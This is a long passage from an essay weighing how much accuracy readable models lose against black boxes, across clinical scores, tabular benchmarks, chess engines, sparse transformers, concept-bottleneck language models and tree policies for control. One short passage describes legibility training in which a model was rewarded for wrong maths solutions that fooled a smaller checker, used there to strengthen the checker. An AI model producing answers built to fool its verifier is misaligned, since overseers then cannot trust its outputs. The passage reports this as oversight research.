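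Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 medical studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability (*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, 2019). In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the published advantage of machine learning in medicine therefore probably came from poor study design.

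"No benefit" is still a little too strong. The estimated difference in AUC is zero, but with an uncertainty of about 0.03 in either direction, for a model with an AUC near 0.75. The typical study also had only 1,250 patients and 19 predictors, too few for a flexible model to learn much that a regression misses.

All of these comparisons leave open how a person should build a small rule. Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications*, give a recipe with three steps, which they call select, regress and round:

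1. Start with no features, add the one that most improves the fit, and repeat until the rule has as many features as the user can handle.
2. Fit a logistic regression to those features alone.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest equals a small whole number, such as 3, and round the rest.

With invented weights for predicting whether a defendant will miss a court date, the last step looks like this:

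```
                   missed a date before   under 25   other charge pending
fitted weight              1.30             0.85            0.35
times 3 / 1.30             3.00             1.96            0.81
points                     3                2               1
```

Rounding and unit weights do little harm for the same reason. The selection step matters more because it replaces the expert who chose the predictors in the older studies.

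Jung and colleagues tried the recipe in 22 domains and found that the rules rivaled complex models that used far more information. They looked most closely at bail, using more than 100,000 decisions by judges. A rule based only on the defendant's age and number of previously missed court dates did about as well as machine learning on the full record. They estimated that judges who followed this rule could have detained half as many people with hardly any rise in missed court dates.

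The comparison with machine learning is more reliable than the comparison with judges. Nobody knows whether a detained defendant would have come to court, so the comparison with judges relies on estimates from similar defendants whom judges released. If judges detained people for good reasons that aren't in the records, those estimates make the rule look better than it is.

### What a gap means for a thousand patients

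Hospital warning scores are one of the clearest cases in which a readable model loses accuracy. Nurses in many countries use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for seven bedside observations such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Dana Edelson and colleagues (2024) compared six warning systems on 362,926 hospital stays, of which 4.6% led to intensive care or death. NEWS had an AUC of 0.829, while the best system, eCART, had 0.895. eCART uses boosted trees, a method that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the sum so far.

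Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a smaller gap in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They trained four kinds of black box, including boosted trees and neural networks, on eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, ranging from heart disease to spam. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear rule.

On some data the gap nearly disappears. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify people who had already had a heart attack among 442,067 Americans who answered a health survey. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model, had an AUC of 0.843. The best of the ten, a neural network called TabICL, had 0.844.

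AUC alone does not determine how many patients a model finds. For a rough figure, suppose that each model's scores follow a bell curve among the ill and another of the same width among the well, and that the hospital accepts false alarms for 10% of the well. Then out of 1,000 patients:

| Comparison | Patients who are ill | Found by the complex model | Found by the readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
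| eCART and NEWS | 46 | 32 | 24 |
| Average black box and additive model | 100 | 75 | 70 |
| TabICL and EBM | 57 | 32 | 32 |

The illness rates in the first and last rows come from the studies, but the 100 in the middle row is an assumption. Missing eight more patients per 1,000 is a serious loss for a hospital. Missing five more may be acceptable if the readable model prevents some other error. The last row shows no loss. If only 10 patients in 1,000 were ill, the gap in the middle row would shrink from five patients to 0.5.

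Part of eCART's lead, like that of the neural network for stroke risk, probably comes from extra inputs. It uses laboratory results and recent trends, which NEWS leaves out so that a nurse can add up the score at the bedside. An additive model run on a computer could use all those inputs, and a person could still read its curves, but Edelson and colleagues did not test one. The study also included the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary system that counts as artificial intelligence, and its AUC of 0.808 was below that of NEWS. Edelson helped to develop eCART, so an independent replication would be useful.

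Selbæk and Hammer gave every model the same inputs, so their 0.017 is closer to the loss caused by the readable form itself. They attribute it to interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another, because a sum of separate curves can't express them. Some of it may come from failing to find the best additive model, since they fitted only one kind. Replacing the curves with straight lines increased the loss by another 0.017.

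In the heart-attack survey, the choice of inputs affected AUC more than ten times as much as the choice of model. Earlier studies of the same kind of data had reported AUCs near 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got the same result until they removed two inputs, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan. Both often follow from a heart attack, so they reveal the outcome the models are meant to predict. Without them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, and all ten were within 0.0045 of each other.

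Much larger losses do occur. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, compared models by macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms in each category and equals 1 for a perfect model:

| Task | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above a threshold | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
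| Type of forest | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |
| Rating of a car | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |

A linear rule loses little on the income and credit tasks but is useless on the last three, the forest, car and gesture tasks. A tree recovers most of the loss on the forest and car tasks but only about half on the gesture task. The trees may have been too large to read in full.

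### The benchmarks of 2026

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent comparison of readable methods, on 216 data sets, in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They count sixteen methods, nine for predicting quantities and seven for yes-or-no answers, with four appearing in both groups. None is a black box, so the study measures what people lose by choosing one readable form over another, not by requiring readability.

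The choice of readable model matters a lot when predicting quantities. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best, while linear rules came near the bottom. For yes-or-no answers, EBMs had a slight lead and the results of most other methods overlapped. Billa and colleagues also report an "interpretability tax", by which they mean longer training times, not lower accuracy.

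The benchmark *TabArena* includes black boxes. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting the rest because they were duplicates, too small, unrealistic or otherwise unsuitable. *TabArena* ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system. A method with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of data sets. The scale is set so that a random forest with default settings scores 1,000.

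*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full ranking of 99 entries as of October 2026. The top entries are pretrained tabular networks. Developers train each network once, usually on a great many artificial tables. For a new table, the network uses the rows with known answers as examples and predicts the remaining rows without further training.

| Method | All 51 data sets | 38 with categories to predict | 13 with quantities to predict |
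|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1,410 | 1,416 | 1,514 |
| EBM, an additive model | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 |
| Linear rule | 988 | 1,070 | 435 |

The last three rows show each method at its best, after tuning and after averaging several versions of the model. On these ratings, boosted trees should beat the EBM on 71% of data sets, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on 98%. The EBM falls further behind when the task is to predict a quantity, where boosted trees are expected to win 89% of the time.

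Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, so a method that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. Cheng and colleagues also compare errors on each data set. On average, the best method's error is 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 17.1% lower than LightGBM's. If those averages held on a single data set where the EBM had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have about 0.904 and the best method about 0.921. The EBM's gap of 0.004 to LightGBM would hardly matter for most purposes, but its gap of 0.021 to the best method would be slightly larger than the one Selbæk and Hammer found.

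LightGBM's lead over the EBM also depends on tuning. With default settings the EBM has 1,192 points and LightGBM 1,184.

Other studies from 2026 mostly agree that additive models and boosted trees perform similarly. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports average AUCs of 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9080 for the EBM on 24 real data sets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) ranks the EBM above XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, for predicting quantities, though below a pretrained network. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) is less favorable to readable models. Its model lets the curve for one input change with the value of another, but closed only about a third of the gap between plain additive models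 and XGBoost. It did worse than XGBoost on 11 of 14 data sets when predicting quantities and on 4 of 10 when predicting categories.

Pretrained networks have limits too. *TabArena* covers tables with independent rows, at most 250,000 of them for training. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that the openly available networks did well on tables with up to 100,000 rows, but did worse than tuned traditional methods on larger tables and on grouped data, where several rows may belong to the same patient or customer.

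The EBM usually learns surfaces for pairs of inputs as well as one curve per input. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these surfaces are often too irregular to check against what experts know, and restricts each one to a single smooth bump. On six data sets, the restricted model was about as accurate as an additive model without pairs and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted surfaces.

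Elhadri and colleagues' neural network has the same problem, but worse. They call it fully interpretable because it adds up features that short rules describe. It scores 0.878 on the forest task, but its decisions there involve an average of 115 active features. Many of the rules they print for other tasks also cover less than half of the cases they are supposed to describe.

The readable model with the best benchmark results is among the hardest to read. The *TabArena* ranking includes no points scores or small single trees. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* tests compact sets of rules, which trailed the EBM and boosted trees by 0.006 to 0.014 of AUC on average. This difference is modest, but it is several times the gap between the EBM and LightGBM on real data. On this evidence, most of the loss in performance comes from making an additive model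 small enough to check, and relatively little from making a boosted tree additive.

### Why noise leaves room for simple models

Small losses are common in these comparisons. Rudin explains them with one of Breiman's own ideas, which she uses to argue against his dilemma. Breiman noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. Breiman used the effect to criticize statisticians who treated a well-fitting model as a true picture of how the data arose, since another model might fit just as well and give a different picture.

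Her argument starts with noise, where two cases with identical inputs can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample. A flexible model then fits accidents of its training data and does badly on new cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class of models, a larger share of which are about equally good. If simple functions can also closely approximate the more complex good ones, some of the good models will be simple enough to read.

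An invented example shows how noise brings a simple model into the set. Suppose a complex model is wrong on 5% of cases and a simple one on 8%. Now let chance reverse a quarter of all outcomes. A model is then wrong when it would have been right and the outcome flipped, or when it would have been wrong and the outcome did not flip:

```
error with noise = 0.75 × error + 0.25 × (1 - error)

                                     no noise     with noise
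complex model                          5.0%         27.5%
simple model                           8.0%         29.0%
difference, in points                  3.0           1.5
standard error with 1,000 cases      0.7-0.9         1.4
```

Noise halves the difference in error between the two models and makes each measured error less certain. If the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within two points of the best, the simple model is in the set only when there is noise.

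The last step of the argument treats each model as a point, with similar models near each other. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance. If the Rashomon set contains a ball of that radius, the simple model nearest the ball's center lies inside the ball, so it is also a good model. If the set contains four such balls that do not overlap, it contains at least four good simple models.

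This requires enough noise to make the Rashomon set large, and a simple class that can approximate the complex one. When both conditions hold, accuracy and simplicity can't conflict sharply. Rudin's own experience fits the argument. From 2007 she worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, but the power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped her team correct the data.

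### Where the argument fails

The amount of noise in a task depends on which inputs the model receives. Whether a patient will get worse may look like chance given only seven bedside observations, but much less so once laboratory results are added. Each informative input removes some of the noise, which makes a simple model less likely to perform as well as a complex one. A hospital that collects better data may therefore find that its old points score is a worse choice than before.

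Some noise exists only in the records. Suppose that in the invented example clerks, not chance, had reversed a quarter of the outcomes. A test on those records would still show a difference of 1.5 points, but the readable model would be wrong about three more real patients in every hundred than the complex one. The errors in the records would make the two models look closer in accuracy than they are.

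The second condition can fail even when the data are very noisy. If the outcome depends on combinations of inputs, no sum of separate curves will come close to the best complex model. The argument explains why simple and complex models so often perform almost equally well, but nobody knows in advance how well a simple class approximates the best complex model, so an analyst still has to train both kinds and compare them. Even when the argument holds, every good simple model may be slightly worse than the best model, by whatever margin the analyst has called "close". A margin of half a percentage point is too small to detect reliably in a study of 1,000 patients, but it means 5,000 extra errors in a million decisions.

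A lack of noise doesn't rule out a readable model either. Logistic regression did poorly on the car ratings because a linear rule has the wrong form for them. The ratings come from a small hierarchy of rules that people wrote down, so a perfectly accurate readable model exists.

Rudin goes further than the argument supports when she writes that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, "because they can't." On the heart-attack survey the gain was only 0.001 of AUC. But lending, Hoadley's own field, is noisy too, and *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) finds that TabPFN-3, a pretrained network, had a higher average AUC than CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 data sets about loan defaults. The number of wins doesn't show that the advantage is large, but such a consistent result is hard to attribute to luck. The Rashomon argument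 shows that simple models can come close on noisy data, but it doesn't rule out a better learner outperforming them.

Rudin sets images and language apart because she regards them as problems without noise. A photograph either contains a chair or it doesn't, so a model can keep making real improvements until it is almost never wrong. The older results fit this view. Breiman's forests gained most on digits and letters, Hand's linear rule made six times as many errors as the best method on patches of photographs, and Holte's one-feature rule failed worst on chess positions, where the rules of the game determine the answer.

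Language fits this account less well. Even a careful reader often can't be sure of the next word in a text, so predicting it is a noisy problem, but large neural networks do it far better than any short rule. The second condition fails here, because no small formula comes close to what the network computes.

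## The case that much is lost: images, chess and language

People who expect readable policies to lose a lot of capability point to the lead of neural networks on images and text. They think the patterns that matter in a picture or a sentence are too numerous and interdependent to write down. If they are right, no good readable rules exist, so a better search for them won't help much.

### Sutton's lesson

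The best-known argument of this sort is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton describes a pattern he finds throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that improve with more of it eventually win. Sutton names two such methods, search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

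His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About 20 years later, search succeeded in Go, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, researchers dropped hand-designed image features once neural networks did better without them.

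Sutton's history counts against knowledge that people put in by hand, but a policy can be readable without such knowledge. A computer can learn a points score or a small tree from data without an expert choosing the weights. Search is also readable, since the basic procedure fits on a page. The history implies a large loss for readable policies only if what learning discovers is too complicated for a short form. Sutton does claim this, calling the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and saying the same of the outside world, including space and objects. If he is right, the representation gap is large on any task that depends on such things.

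The essay doesn't measure that gap, and Sutton chose the examples himself. None of them involves tabular data, such as records of borrowers or patients, where simple models often come close to the best. But there is a specific reason to think he is right about images and text.

### From pixels and words to named facts

A scoring rule starts from facts that people have already identified. The stroke-risk score CHADS2 can add a point for diabetes because a doctor has already diagnosed it. A color photograph of a chair at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, consists of 150,528 brightness values, and no single value means anything on its own. If the camera turns slightly, nearly all the values change, even though the chair is the same. A rule that gives a point for a dark pixel in row 40, column 112 works only for chairs that cover that spot.

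So something has to turn the pixels into facts first. The early steps can be simple. Subtracting each pixel's brightness from that of its right-hand neighbor gives a large difference wherever there is a sharp vertical edge. A convolution applies one small calculation like this at every position, so it treats an edge the same way wherever the edge appears. An image network stacks many layers of convolutions, and training sets the numbers in all of them. The later layers respond to combinations of combinations of edges and colors, most of which have no name.

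Earlier researchers tried to specify for themselves what identifies an object, describing it by its edges, by "generalized cylinders" (solid shapes built around an axis), or by SIFT features (numerical summaries of distinctive patches). According to Sutton, modern networks keep only convolution and a few built-in invariances, which prevent irrelevant changes to a picture from changing the answer. Convolution itself encodes the human knowledge that a chair is a chair wherever it appears in the picture. It probably survived because it is so general.

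Words look more like named facts than pixels do, but their meaning depends on the words around them. Suppose a rule for judging reviews gives +1 for "good" and -1 each for "bad" and "not". It gives "not bad at all" a score of -2, although the reviewer liked the product. We could add a special rule for "not bad", but a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word pieces has ten billion possible adjacent pairs, and even a complete list of them wouldn't cover "not, to my surprise, bad".

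In the older studies of scoring rules, people supplied the named facts, as Einhorn's doctors did by examining biopsies. A readable rule may lose little when people can do this, but a system that has to start from the pixels will either be partly unreadable or lose most of its capability.

### How Stockfish replaced its evaluation

Chess puts a number on the loss, because one program has run with both a hand-written and a learned judge of positions. Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers develop, and it regularly wins the championships for chess programs. Like most engines, it combines a search with an evaluation function, which gives any position a number for how good it is. The simplest evaluation function is a points score that players learn as beginners:

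```
evaluation = pawns + 3 × (knights + bishops) + 5 × rooks + 9 × queens
             (each counted as White's pieces minus Black's)
```

If White has an extra rook but two fewer pawns, White is 3 points ahead in material. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation added many other chess concepts to this count, such as king safety. Experts wrote the terms, and the project tuned them by playing huge numbers of test games.

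The search looks several moves ahead and evaluates the positions it reaches. It saves time by dropping moves that can't be best, a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose it has found a move that keeps White half a pawn ahead whatever Black replies. It then tries another move and finds a reply that wins a knight for Black. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies, because this one already makes the move worse than the first.

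In August 2020 the developers added a neural network that could take over the evaluation. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network's inputs are basic facts about where the pieces stand. It was trained on millions of positions, each scored by a moderately deep search, so it learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one. The network also takes little compute to run, because its first layer adds up contributions from the pieces on their squares. When a knight moves, the program subtracts the contribution of the old square and adds that of the new one instead of recalculating the whole sum.

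The project then played the version with the network against the version with the hand-written evaluation:

| Time for each side | Processor threads | Network's wins | Draws | Network's losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds, plus 0.1 per move | 1 | 24,193 | 27,264 | 8,543 | 92.8 |
| 20 seconds, plus 0.2 per move | 8 | 12,756 | 24,567 | 2,677 | 89.5 |

A lead of about 90 Elo points means that the network's side scored 63% of the available points, counting a draw as half. The margin of error is about two Elo points. In the second match, both sides had up to 16 times as much computing, but the lead hardly shrank, so deeper search did not make up for the weaker evaluation. The network's side won even though an engine with the network typically examines about half as many positions per second, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation.

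For a while the engine used both evaluations. On the day the network arrived, a change recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) reserved it for positions with roughly equal material, because the older evaluation was faster. Over the next five releases, the engine came to use the hand-written evaluation only for nearly decided positions, and in 2023 the developers deleted it. In a note reprinted in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the engine's strength. It took up about a quarter of Stockfish's code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by about two points.

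Those two points measure the value of the last remaining use of the hand-written evaluation, not the difference between the two evaluations. Stockfish's documentation puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the later networks, though it doesn't list the test behind that figure. With that gap, the stronger side would score about 81%.

Neither 90 nor 250 measures the representation gap. The developers froze the hand-written evaluation in 2020 and kept improving the network, so some of the growth from 90 to 250 reflects where they spent their effort. The 2020 figure of 90 is the fairer comparison, because experts had worked on the hand-written evaluation for years and the network was new. But nobody knows how good the best readable evaluation would be, and the hand-written one sets only a lower limit on that.

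The engine also kept a good deal of human knowledge. A learned network now judges positions, but the search is still ordinary code that programmers write and revise. People have also improved the network by adding chess concepts to its inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. These releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points over their predecessors, although the totals include changes to other parts of the engine.

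A person could understand every line of Stockfish's program and still be unable to work out why it chose a move, because on the fastest hardware it can examine more than 500 million positions per second. This was already a problem when the evaluation was hand-written. People could read the code and check each rule, such as the value of a rook, but they couldn't foresee how the rules would play out over millions of positions.

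The loss of 90 or 250 points matters only to someone who needs the strongest possible play. Programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, so a hand-written evaluation is more than strong enough to beat any person.

### Language models with most of their connections removed

No hand-written program comes close to a modern language model, so researchers can't repeat the chess comparison for language. Instead, they have tried to make the network itself easier to read and measured how much worse it performs.

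In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made transformers easier to interpret by removing connections. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Normally each unit in it takes input from a great many others, so each calculation is spread across the network. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights, or connection strengths, to zero. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights left. The sparsest models had only about one weight in 1,000 left.

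To test whether this made the models easier to understand, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit ruined performance, which is good evidence that the model used it.

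A reader can follow the whole circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has occurred, and another records whether it was single or double. An attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, then carries the type of mark to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and here reading the circuit revealed a flaw. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, then checking whether the average is above a threshold. With invented numbers and a threshold of 0.22:

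```
flat list, 5 tokens so far:       1 / 5  = 0.20   one bracket (right)
nested list, 8 tokens so far:     2 / 8  = 0.25   two brackets (right)
nested list, 40 tokens so far:    2 / 40 = 0.05   one bracket (wrong)
```

Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause the model to make errors, and testing confirmed it. People hope to find this sort of error by reading a model. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability.

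For the same capability, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think better methods could reduce the extra computing, but they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones or reach the capability of the leading models.

Larger models ease the trade-off but don't remove it. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. If the network grows while the number of nonzero weights stays the same, the circuits get smaller and the predictions get better. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They mention the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a goal for future research models, and GPT-3 had 175 billion weights.

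This level of readability also covers few behaviors. Researchers explained three circuits by hand, all of which looked simple, and each took one person about a day. They only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. A useful language model does far more than choose brackets, and at a day per circuit, explaining 10,000 behaviors of this size would take one person about 40 working years.

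One way to avoid the loss of capability is to keep the ordinary model and train a sparse one to match it layer by layer, with translations between the two. In early tests, changing the type of quotation mark recorded in the sparse model and translating the change back made the ordinary model choose the other mark. But people would then be reading a different model from the one that runs, so what they read may not match what the running model does, which is the usual objection to explanations.

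Later work has refined these results more than it has changed them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether people can explain single weights, using OpenAI's sparse model and others. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This helps people inspect parts of a model, but it falls well short of explaining what millions of weights do together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes sparsity as a tradeoff between capability and interpretability, one that improves with larger models.

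### Answers that people can check

Another approach leaves the network unreadable and trains it to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer can make its written solutions harder to follow. So they also trained a small model to judge whether solutions were correct, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. In other rounds they rewarded the larger model for wrong solutions that the small one accepted, and training on these made the small model a better judge. People working under a time limit became better at judging solutions from the version rewarded for correct ones, but that version was less accurate than a model trained for correctness alone.

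This works when checking an answer is easier than finding it and someone has time to check. A person can go through a proof line by line, but nobody can approve a spacecraft's engine commands 50 times a second. A clear solution may also differ from how the network reached the answer, so checking one solution gives little evidence of how the model will handle the next problem.

### Networks with readable parts

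People who build readable models reply that a network can have readable parts, so we don't have to choose between a short rule and a completely opaque network. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built an image network that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with typical patches from its training pictures. It can then show, for example, which stored wing a wing in the photograph resembles. On 200 species of birds, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary network it was built on.

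A related design, the concept bottleneck, has the network first estimate facts that people have named and then add them up. With invented weights:

```
robin score = 2.0 × red breast + 1.0 × thin beak - 1.5 × webbed feet
red breast  = the output of a neural network that reads 150,528 numbers
```

Anyone who knows birds can check the first line, and can look at a photograph to see whether the network is right about the red breast. But they can't read the second line to find out what the network will do with a new photograph, in poor light or with a red leaf in front of the bird. The stored patches have a similar problem. A person can see two wings side by side, but the network calculates how similar they are, and it may be using features the person doesn't notice. The small loss of accuracy is therefore the loss from making only the last step readable. Turning pixels into facts, which is most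 of the computation, is still as hard to check as before.

The named facts may also carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose the network's output for "red breast" is 0.9 for robins and 0.7 for another red-breasted bird. A reader would take both numbers as "yes", but the final sum can use the difference to tell the birds apart. Researchers call this concept leakage, and it raises accuracy but makes the readable line a less faithful description of the decision.

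The largest test of named concepts is now in language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with eight billion weights and a layer of concepts just before the output. To get the named concepts, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags by meaning and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 names. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of three parts: the named concepts, about three times as many unnamed concepts that the model formed itself, and a remainder.

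Madsen and colleagues argue that the concept layer reduces capability only slightly. They trained small models with and without it across a thousandfold range of compute, and report a small penalty that stayed constant as the models grew. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

That is encouraging, and far better than a hundredfold increase in computing, but the evidence has gaps. The other large models came from other groups and used different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer. The small-scale comparison does, but in the smallest models the concept layer made up 89% of the weights. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this holds the small models back, which makes the benefit of increasing model size look greater than it is. They allowed for this when they predicted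 that Steerling-8B's prediction error would be 2.61, but it was slightly higher, at 2.72.

The more important question is how much of the model the names cover. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the size of the scores in Steerling-8B, but that figure includes the unnamed ones. An invented token shows the difference:

```
score = 2 (named concepts) + 5 (unnamed concepts) + 1 (remainder) = 8
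share from all concepts    = 7 / 8 = 88%
share from named concepts  = 2 / 8 = 25%
```

They also tried removing the remainder, the part that belongs to no concept, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. Even with about 100,000 unnamed concepts, the model lost so much capability that they put the remainder back.

The names did fairly well with human readers. Nine people who saw only the words most typical of a concept found a recognizable idea 55% of the time and no clear idea 17% of the time. When people rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who had written them, the machine's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names by other people averaged 3.50. This shows that the concepts make sense as labels for text, but not that each one means the same thing inside the network. When Madsen and colleagues tried to make a late version of the model write about chosen concepts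 by turning them up directly, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. They blamed this on the lack of such interventions in training, and added some in a later stage.

Madsen and colleagues claim only that people can trace an output to certain inputs and concepts, not that they can understand the whole model. Tracing is useful for investigating why the model wrote a particular word, but much less useful for ruling out an influence. For example, even if the concepts for a job applicant's sex contributed nothing to an answer, the same information could still have reached it through the unnamed concepts, the remainder, or a named concept such as "sports".

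## Readable policies for control tasks: how they are trained and what they score

Control tasks often avoid the trouble with pixels because their inputs are already named quantities, such as speed and tilt. But they have no list of correct actions for a program to learn from. A program can fit a points score to hospital records because they include which patients had a stroke. For the lander, nobody has recorded which engine it should have fired at each step, and the return measures only how well a whole run went.

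Researchers either train a readable policy to copy a neural network that has already learned the task or search directly for a readable policy with a high return. A good score is more informative than a bad one. The representation gap for trees of a given size can't be larger than the distance between any such tree's return and the best possible return, so a small tree that scores well shows that the gap is small. If the tree scores badly, the gap may be large, or training may have missed a better tree of the same size.

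### Copying a neural network

The simplest way to copy a network, called behavior cloning, is to let it perform the task many times, record each situation and the action it took, and fit a tree to the records. This turns control into an ordinary prediction task, but the records cover only situations the network reaches. A network that lands a craft well rarely tilts it by 40 degrees, so the tree has few or no examples of how to recover from such a tilt. After a few mistakes, the tree faces situations unlike any in the records and makes more mistakes. In the worst case, the loss in performance grows with the square of the number of steps in the task.

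Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) fitted trees once to the recorded actions of their best models in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. On cart-pole, where the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the best models scored the full 500 and the tree averaged 66. On the lander, the best model averaged 98 and the tree averaged -281.

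Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". With a network as the teacher and a tree as the student, it works like this:

1. Train a neural network on the task.
2. Let the network control the craft, record its action in each situation, and fit a tree to the records.
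3. Let the tree control the craft, and record the situations it gets into.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those situations, and add its answers to the records.
5. Fit a new tree to all the records so far, and return to step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in a separate test.

If the first tree tips the craft to 40 degrees and crashes, the second tree's training data includes examples of what the network would do at that angle. Ross and colleagues used the method to train a program to steer in a racing game, with a person as the teacher. A network is a more convenient teacher because it can label 100,000 situations, which would exhaust a person.

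### Weighting situations by the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, show that the student that agrees with the teacher more often can therefore be the one that scores worse. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A hatch just before the left end is worth 30 points, the right end is worth 29.5, and the left end is worth nothing. The teacher walks left and drops through the hatch. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the hatch but scores 0, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and scores 29.5.

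Their method, VIPER, follows the same steps as DAgger but gives each situation *s* a weight:

```
weight(s) = V(s) - min Q(s, a)
```

Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher expects from here on if it takes action *a* now and then continues with its own policy. V(s) is the same figure when the teacher also chooses the current action. The minimum is over all the actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake. With invented numbers for the lander:

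```
                                 V(s)    worst Q    weight
high up and level                 210        206         4
near the ground, falling fast     180         60       120
```

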